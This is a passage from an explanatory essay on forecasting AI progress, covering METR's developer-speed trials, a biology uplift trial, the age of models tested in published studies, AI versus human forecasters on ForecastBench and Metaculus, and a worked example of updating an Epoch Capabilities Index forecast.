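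METR measured the percentage change in average task time when AI was allowed, so a negative result means that AI saved time. The raw change was +34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. Correcting for this reduced the figure to +19%. The table compares this with what people expected and with METR's later results.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
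|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it. They actually needed 71, and afterwards they believed they had needed 48. They misjudged the effect of AI, but they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times.

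Screen recordings suggest that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the AI's low reliability and the developers' close knowledge of their own code. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also thought better models might soon speed up developers on the same projects.

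### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Average times were now shorter with AI, but both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

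A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts 60 of them to 55 minutes and the other 40 to 20 minutes. AI would save 32% of the total time, but a trial that left out those 40 tasks would measure a saving of only 8%.

METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. However, developers' dislike of working without AI is weak evidence that it makes them faster. In the first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The participant may have been describing effort as much as time, and some developers in the first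 trial also said that AI made the work easier.

METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole study. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI might refuse to join, and METR would need more people to detect the same effect.

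The 19% slowdown found in the first trial is probably out of date even for the developers who took part, and METR has no reliable figure to replace it. The two intervals for returning developers barely overlap, which suggests a real change, but only ten of the original 16 came back.

### The biology trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps untrained people acquire laboratory skills that somebody could misuse. They randomly gave 77 of their 153 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

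So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with this success rate would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The participants with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

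After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This unplanned analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses far more of the data.

Specialists and superforecasters had expected a much larger benefit. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27% of participants would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it, and both figures were too high. The experts who forecast METR's first trial had also expected AI to help far more than it did. Forecasters can therefore underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate how much AI helps the people who use it.

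Performance on computer-based tasks may also be a poor guide to performance in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and related coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 3.5 times as high with AI, still well above the estimate of 1.4 for laboratory work. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose.

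The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, not to later models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, or the effect of AI combined with extra tools. But adding benchmark gains to these results wouldn't give the effect of a current model either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much of the work was physical. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

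### How old the tested models are

Most published studies of AI are much simpler than these trials. Researchers give a model a set of questions and report how many it gets right. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers of this kind from medicine, law, coding, education and science, mostly published between 2022 and April 2026. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best model available at the time of the test.

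The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best score on the Epoch index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The papers' gap grew by about four points a year. It would have grown even if researchers had always tested models of the same age, because the best score has risen faster since April 2024.

The 10.45 figure depends on a guess, because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text give the date of testing. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a full year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. For the 746 papers with a known date and a scored model, it is 3.52 points, but authors who report the date may also be more careful about using recent models. The typical gap at the time of testing could therefore lie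 anywhere from 3.52 to 10.45 points.

Readers also have to allow for the time since the test. In April 2026, the best model in newly published papers was on average about 22 points behind the best available model, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. In 206 papers from the first months of 2026, the best model tested was GPT-4, released three years earlier. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release.

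These delays would do less harm if papers limited their conclusions to the models they tested, but about half of the abstracts (52.5%) draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor had an AI model classify the papers, then corrected this figure using a sample that two people had also classified. They had suspected that papers with unfavourable conclusions used weaker models, but found no evidence of this.

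Medicine has the largest literature. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, only 19 of these were prospective randomised trials. An earlier review of 142 studies, *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, found that 114 of the 218 model tests used GPT-3.5. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures the delay in time instead of capability, and finds that the period between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication has also been growing.

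### What goes out of date and what lasts

Some findings about AI tools last much longer than others, so Prasad, a doctor who writes about medical research, is too harsh when he considers comparisons of medical AI tools useless by the time they appear. The paper he complains about appeared in June 2026, but the researchers had tested the tools between autumn 2025 and February 2026.

A failure rate goes out of date quickly. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which people often got wrong health advice from AI. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time the study came out, ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2. The error rate described products that most readers were no longer using. But the study attributed most of the errors to how people asked their questions. That explanation may hold for longer, because a new model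 doesn't change the people using it, although a model that asks better follow-up questions could weaken it too.

A claim that AI cannot do something is even easier to disprove, because one success is enough. The tested model itself might have succeeded under other settings. Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and estimate that nine changes, such as using an older model, turning off reasoning and removing tools, would together lower it to 9.9%. They measured only some of these effects on the test itself and estimated the rest from similar comparisons, so the 9.9% is an illustration. Someone who read only that figure could easily mistake it for what AI in general can do. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts report whether it was on.

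When a study shows that AI can do a task, that finding stays valid longer than most others. If a model has done the task without hidden help and without having seen the answer in training, AI can do that task, even if later models fail at it. But one success doesn't show that AI can do it reliably or cheaply.

Findings about people can also outlast the models. METR's first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about whether AI makes them faster, which is a reason to distrust reports of large speed-ups from staff at AI companies. But people don't always overrate AI. In the biology trial, participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The safer conclusion is that researchers should measure AI's effect instead of asking people to estimate it.

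A good method can remain useful after the models it was used to study are superseded, though it can become harder to apply. METR's method of randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI is still sound, but it requires people who are willing to do the other tasks without it. Outside studies are useful even when they are slow. The law professor Julia Powles told Axios that without them, the only checks on AI systems would be inside the companies that build them.

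### What company data say about newer models

A disappointing result from 2025 may still apply even though models have improved. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the old tests with newer models, so they can't say how many results would change. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers, while people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether it was done well. When the best models could do hour-long benchmark tasks about half the time, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

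In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam makes this argument with data from AI companies. OpenAI published success rates for its internal research tasks in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours.

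Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools. This adjustment favours AI, which makes his argument more cautious.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who don't know the particular project, and someone who does can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only threefold or fourfold. The 80% standard also makes the horizons sound very short. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's tasks, 16 minutes at 80% would correspond to almost three hours at 50%.

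Even the full gap would matter less if AI were improving equally fast on both kinds of task. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Forecasts based on benchmarks would then have the right rate of improvement but expect each level of capability nearly two years too early. Naam argues that the rate is wrong too, but his evidence of slower growth covers only four months at OpenAI, from June to October. Google's chart shows a single period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

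The mix of tasks may also have changed. As models improve, researchers will probably expect more of them and give them harder and vaguer work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even though the models are getting better. Similarly, METR's second trial may have underestimated how much AI helps, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

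Public debate has mostly not addressed these details. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses an article by Naam to answer a critic who had cited METR's time horizons, the Epoch index and RE-Bench as evidence of exponential growth. One Useful Thing interprets METR's series in the opposite way to Naam, as eight doublings since GPT-4 that have already changed how people work. It accepts that AI's abilities remain uneven but doesn't discuss the company data. OpenAI or Google could test Naam's claim about the pace of progress by keeping a fixed set of real tasks and running every new model on it.

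## Experiments on human and machine forecasters

Psychologists have studied errors in forecasting since the 1960s. Most of the experiments used laboratory puzzles or questions about geopolitics, so it is unclear how much of the resulting advice applies to forecasting AI. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, which have begun to rival the best human forecasters and share some of their weaknesses.

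### Errors found in the laboratory

People who extrapolate by eye greatly underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave participants a pollution index that was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 after another five years. Adding the latest yearly increase, 93, each year gives only 613. Often, two thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

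A forecaster making the same mistake about AI would treat repeated doubling as growth by a fixed amount. Suppose the longest time horizon has gone from 2.5 hours to 5 in the past four months. Adding 2.5 hours every four months gives 12.5 hours a year from now, while doubling every four months gives 40. The forecaster can avoid the error by calculating instead of guessing. However, a low forecast doesn't prove that she made the error, since she may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown.

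*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found a related error in American survey data. Respondents estimated the total repayments on $1,000 of furniture bought over 12 months, then the interest rate this implied. For repayments of $1,200, many people would say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the buyer owes less each month. Households that underestimated the rate more tended to borrow more and save less. A company could similarly quote the correct doubling time for AI but budget as if progress came in equal steps.

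People also change their minds too little when the evidence is strong, an error that Ward Edwards (1968) called conservatism. In his best-known example, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds the reverse. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each chip before drawing the next. If eight are red and four are blue, the chance that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but most people say between 70% and 80%.

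A forecaster who revises her view only slightly after a new AI model beats her expectations on test after test may be too conservative, or she may be sensibly allowing for overlap in the evidence. Twelve benchmark results from one model are less independent than twelve chips drawn from a bag. If the results carried only a third as much independent information as the chips, the right answer would be 76%, which is what Edwards' participants typically said.

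Prediction intervals are usually too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various quantities, such as annual US egg production. More than a third of the ranges missed, when only one in fifty should have. About a fifth of the ranges the students gave after seeing their results still missed. People forecasting AI have made the same mistake, including Hypermind's forecasters on MATH in 2021 and the AI Digest survey's participants on revenue in 2025.

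### What the Good Judgment Project changed

The largest experiment on improving forecasts was part of a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, whose data Augenblick and Rabin later used to study belief movement. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working, so it could distinguish the causes of accuracy from mere correlates. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

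Some volunteers took a probability course lasting less than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the course improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11% over the tournament's four years. An improvement of 10% would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18.

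Others worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons online. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that teams were about 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project then put the top 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, into elite teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. At the recent pace, about six AI models would take the lead on the Epoch index in 300 days.

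When the project combined forecasts, it also gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It then moved the average further from 50%, because each person holds only part of the available information and is therefore too cautious. According to *Superforecasting*, the project beat the tournament's control group by about 60% in the first year. That figure includes the effects of recruitment, training and teamwork, so it doesn't show how much the extra weight on recent forecasts helped.

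Favouring recent forecasts should matter more for AI, where a forecast can be out of date within weeks. It wouldn't always help, though. In the AI Digest survey, dropping the forecasts made before o3 would have made the median for FrontierMath slightly less accurate. Moving the average away from 50% is riskier. If forecasters all read the same few charts, they have little separate information to combine, and the adjustment only makes the average overconfident.

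### Frequent small updates

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the same tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the least accurate tended to restate their first answer or make rare, large revisions.

Much of this evidence is correlational. People who updated often also looked at more information and scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness. Those who made small changes were more accurate largely because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. A poor forecaster who copied the small changes would stay close to a bad first forecast. The randomly assigned training improved accuracy partly through smaller revisions, which is some evidence of a causal link. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't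 randomly assign the size of people's revisions.

How much a forecaster should change a probability at each update also depends on how the information arrives. If a rational forecaster starts at 30%, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves. A typical change is √(0.21/20), or about 10 points, if the information arrives in 20 equal pieces, and √0.21, or about 46 points, if it all arrives in one announcement.

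### Steep trends and sudden releases

Many questions about AI are closer to the second case. After Minerva's sudden jump on MATH, anyone who revised in five-point steps would have been wrong for weeks. Between releases, a good forecaster may make many small revisions, mostly downwards as a deadline approaches, and then one large jump. She would score worse on Atanasov's measure than a forecaster of elections, even though she had made no mistake.

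The advice to start from how often similar events have happened is harder to apply. For a coup or an election, the forecaster can count past cases. For a benchmark, she could count the years in which the score hardly moved, or extend its growth rate, and the two methods give very different answers. Counting the years with little change assumes that things mostly stay as they are, which is usually right in geopolitics. Metaculus even tells its AI forecasters, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

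Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) asks whether this habit explains why skilled human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Some experts consulted for the essay saw no special problem. They thought the misses of 2022 to 2026 were one large error, because all AI capabilities rise together, and that later forecasts may well miss in the other direction. Others suspected that a broad theory, such as the idea that more computing power reliably produces better models, may work better for forecasting AI than counting past cases.

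The contests don't settle who forecasts AI progress best. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the language-model questions of 2022, but perhaps only because they had heard about newer results. Some people who expected fast progress overestimated benchmark scores in 2025. The safest lessons from the Good Judgment Project are probably those that don't assume slow change, such as pooling independent estimates and checking for news often.

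### Language models against human forecasters

People disagreed widely about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's prediction of 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's of one or two. The institute runs ForecastBench, which tests language models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the benchmark's trend and expected models to match the best human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

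AI systems probably drew level with superforecasters on the benchmark a few months before that central date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, has several language models research a question and forecast separately, then has another model weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference like the one observed about 41% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

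The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when thirty-nine superforecasters answered once. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions so that it can compare them with models answering different questions today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the original project had found that teamwork helps. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The scoring also favours the humans, because it uses the median of the group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a single member's forecast.

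Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by simply repeating that price. On a scale where saying 50% to everything earns 50 points and perfection earns 100, the figures for August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
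|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, so most systems would have done better to copy it. A high score on these questions may therefore reflect the market price more than the model's own forecasting ability. The published scores also change over time. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Anyone who compared the April human score with the August machine score would wrongly conclude that the humans were well ahead.

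Metaculus keeps its human comparison up to date by asking ten professional forecasters, or Pros, some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. It combines each group's forecasts and scores the bots against the Pros. A score of zero means the two groups performed equally. The earlier results in the table come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus' own research.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
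|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −1.3, the difference is about 1%. A line fitted to the first four seasons would have shown no improvement. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, based on a different series in which every model got the same simple prompt. The best teams of bots, which have more elaborate software, had nearly caught up with the Pros by April. But nine of the ten Pros, scored individually, still beat every bot.

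On 5 September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus' seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four well-funded start-ups. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked at most four months ahead. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI company compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but has since changed his mind.

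### Whether language models revise their forecasts

A model can make a good first forecast and still be poor at revising it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. The models had to answer 330 questions about events in that period, all of which came after their training data ended. Each day, they could search articles published up to that date, see the answers to questions that had just resolved, and revise any of their forecasts.

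The questions had no fixed list of answers, so a model proposed up to five and gave each a probability. Its score on a question was 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. A correct answer given 100% scored 1, no answer scored 0 and a wrong answer given 100% scored −1. A model that gave 60% to a wrong answer and 20% to the right one would score 1 − (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0, the same as for no answer.

GPT 5.5 did best, and its first choice was right on 25% of the questions. Several other models scored below zero, which is worse than not answering. Models that revised more often also tended to improve more, as the people in Atanasov's study did. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its forecast on almost every question and improved a good deal, while GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and did poorly. But DeepSeek's model needed extra prompting, because in early runs it had answered on the first day and then skipped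 through the rest of the period.

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues gave five models the same weak set of starting forecasts, taken from the worst performer. Even the stronger models still scored below zero at the end, although they had access to the forecasts' poor scores. The models also sometimes treated their earlier notes as facts. This looks like Edwards' conservatism, though the models may have left some forecasts unchanged simply because they had 330 questions to manage.

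The same doubt applies to the paper's clearest comparison. GPT 5.5 got 24.8% of 330 questions right (about 82) when it revised its forecasts day by day, and 31.2% (about 103) when it answered each question from scratch the day before the question resolved. The second method removed the model's old forecasts and also had it work on one question at a time, and either change could explain the gain. Someone who uses a language model to forecast AI can get both changes by asking each question again in a new conversation.

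### Why a model's picture of AI is out of date

A language model learns most of what it knows from text that stops at a knowledge cutoff. That text usually includes relatively little about the months just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards. The company then needs months to finish training and testing the model, and customers may use it for a year or more after that.

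A model whose training data end in January might be released in July and still be in use the following January. At about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, the best models would have gained 7.5 points by its release and 15 by the following January. At the usual conversion rate, 15 points correspond to three doublings of the time horizon, so AI could complete tasks eight times as long as the model's training data suggest. A new model's training data also end before anyone has tested it, so without later information, the most capable AI it has read about is an earlier model.

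Old training data make forecasts worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from daily news. Over four years, the models' performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. These questions covered general news, and the decline may be larger on questions about AI because the field changes quickly.

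The easiest remedy is to state today's date, which Metaculus does in its standard prompt. A model can then infer that time has passed, but not what has happened since. Every bot that Metaculus runs for comparison gets the same prompt, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much the date helps. Dates also cause other mistakes. Developers often find that their bots treat an open question as settled and give a nearly certain answer. Metaculus therefore also states in its prompt that the conditions for resolving the question haven't yet been met.

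In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight recent models 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. Searching for information improved every model's forecasts, by an average of 3.4 points on the 50-to-100 scale. The best score was 55.0 without search and about 58 with it. Models that read more pages gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

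FutureSim found a larger effect in a longer test. When Goel and colleagues stopped new articles from arriving, GPT 5.5's share of correct answers fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. The model gave twice as many correct answers when it searched thoroughly, using what it had found to decide what to look for next, as when it made a single query.

Wang and colleagues found that on about a quarter of their questions, models did worse on average than someone saying 50%, whether or not the models could search. A common mistake was trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, which could easily happen with rumours about an AI release. Telling a model to assume that AI is advancing quickly doesn't help either. The experts in Astral Codex Ten's essay said that the model then just raises every estimate related to AI without working out what would follow.

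### How answers leak into the tests

Researchers can test a trend line on past data by hiding the later values, but this is harder with a language model because it can't reliably disregard information from its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore such information and models that didn't have it. A fair test therefore needs events later than everything in the model's training data, but companies may add newer text in the last stages of training.

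Web search creates more ways for information from after the forecast date to reach a forecasting model. An old web page may have been updated, or may show today's headlines beside an old article. A search engine may rank a page highly because later events made it important, or give it the wrong date. Wang and colleagues used an archive of news saved before the forecast date, along with live web pages that a second model checked for later information. The second model was not shown the question or the answer, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it rechecked a sample of 3,087 pages more carefully, it found only 14 that it had let through even though they revealed later information.

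The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. A researcher who writes questions from news articles will mostly ask about things that happened, since newspapers seldom report that nothing changed. FutureSim took its questions from Al Jazeera articles. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points there because it often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment", which might have been a sensible forecast at the time.

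One AI system appeared to beat a crowd of human forecasters on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the result didn't hold up on other questions. The system was ahead only after its developers corrected its probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence, which they hadn't done for the crowd.

ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so that the answers can't leak to the systems being tested, but this delays the results. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a system to its main ranking. The best of the standard bots in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament ran on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had replaced with a newer model before the tournament began.

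## A procedure for keeping a judgement about AI current

A forecaster who wants to keep a numerical forecast of AI capability current can follow eight steps:

1. Date the claim and name the model and the test, so that a later reader can tell whether it still applies.
2. Look up the newest baseline on the day of writing, because an error there carries through the whole calculation.
3. Extrapolate on a scale on which past progress has been roughly a straight line. On other scales, steady progress can look like a slowdown or an acceleration.
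4. Give weight to more than one rate of progress, since nobody can look up a future change of pace.
5. Widen the prediction interval to match past errors, because most people's intervals are too narrow.
6. Write down which observations would change the forecast, and by how much. It is easy to explain away a result after seeing it.
7. Set a review date. Without one, people tend to check only after surprising news.
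8. Score the result and work out which part of the forecast was wrong.

### The best ECI score a year ahead

Suppose a forecaster in early September 2026 wants to predict the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index a year later. The current highest score is 167, for GPT-6 Astra. She records which edition of the index this score comes from, because Lee gives the same model 166.

She can extrapolate by adding points, because the best score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. She would instead extrapolate the logarithm of METR's time horizons and the log-odds of a benchmark percentage.

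Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the rate at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. A later estimate was 14, so she takes 15 as the steady rate. She also considers a doubled rate of 30, which has one precedent, the near doubling of April 2024. Her weights, 60% for the steady rate and 40% for the doubled rate, are a matter of judgement.

- At the steady rate, the score will be 167 + 15 = 182.
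- At the doubled rate, it will be 167 + 30 = 197.
- The weighted mean is 0.6 × 182 + 0.4 × 197 = 188.

Neither rate leads to 188, so she should publish the two separate figures along with the mean.

For the interval, suppose her forecast would typically miss by 5 points even if she knew the rate. Farmer and Lafond's intervals needed to be about 1.4 times as wide as their formula implied, so she uses 7 points. She then combines a bell curve centred on 182 with one centred on 197, in proportion to their weights, and gets an 80% interval from about 175 to 202. The steady rate alone would have given an interval from 173 to 191.

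If she has a record of her own forecasts, she should use that instead of the factor of 1.4. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, only 58% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the result. If errors follow a bell curve, intervals with that record need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain 80% of results.

### What would change the forecast

She sets a review for early December, three months later. By then the steady rate would have taken the record to 170.75 and the doubled rate to 174.5. Bayes' rule tells her how to change the weights: multiply each one by how probable the observed score was at that rate, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. If errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of s, the probability of a score that misses the prediction by d is proportional to

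e^(−d² / 2s²)

Suppose the record turns out to be 174, and s is 2 points.

1. At the steady rate, the prediction misses by 3.25 points, which gives e^(−3.25²/8) = 0.267.
2. At the doubled rate, it misses by 0.5 points, which gives e^(−0.5²/8) = 0.969.
3. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.6 × 0.267 = 0.160 and 0.4 × 0.969 = 0.388.
4. The new weight on the doubled rate is 0.388 / (0.160 + 0.388) = 71%.
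5. Nine months remain, so the steady rate now leads to 174 + 11.25 = 185.25 and the doubled rate to 174 + 22.5 = 196.5.
6. The new mean is 0.29 × 185.25 + 0.71 × 196.5, or about 193.

If s is 4 points, the values in the first two steps become 0.719 and 0.992. The weight on the doubled rate is then 0.397 / (0.431 + 0.397) = 48% and the mean is about 191, so the same record now barely changes her judgement.

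The larger error is probably more realistic. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5's score a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 points. A rise is the difference between two scores, so it includes the errors in both. Progress is also irregular. If a typical yearly shock is 5 points, a typical three-month shock is 5 × √0.25 = 2.5 points. The two score errors and the shock combine to √(2² + 2² + 2.5²) = 3.8 points, or somewhat less if the two models' scores tend to be wrong in the same direction.

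She can do all this in September, before she knows the result. The table shows the weight she would then put on the doubled rate.

| Rise in the record after three months | Error of 2 points | Error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 26% |
| 5 points | 27% | 37% |
| 7 points | 71% | 48% |
| 9 points | 94% | 60% |

### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174. If that is still the record on the review date, the rise appears to be 7 points.

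However, a few days earlier Epoch had changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It also changed the baseline. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 169, so the rise was really 5 points. The weight on the doubled rate should therefore be 27% or 37%, depending on the error, and the mean forecast should be 188 or 189.

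A two-point correction, no larger than the typical error in a single score, reversed the direction of the update. With the corrected baseline, the original forecast would have been 190. The forecaster should lower her forecast slightly after a record, because she had already expected a rise of 5.25 points on average.

A forecast also depends on its starting point, and one that starts from Astra leaves out Astra's own sharp rise over the previous record. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. From Fable 5's 162.5 in June to Fable 5.2's 174 in November, the pace was about 27 points a year, though the June score comes from the old method. The forecaster shouldn't conclude from the 27% probability that a faster rate has become unlikely, because with the more realistic error of 4 points, three months of scores leave her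 close to the 40% she started with.

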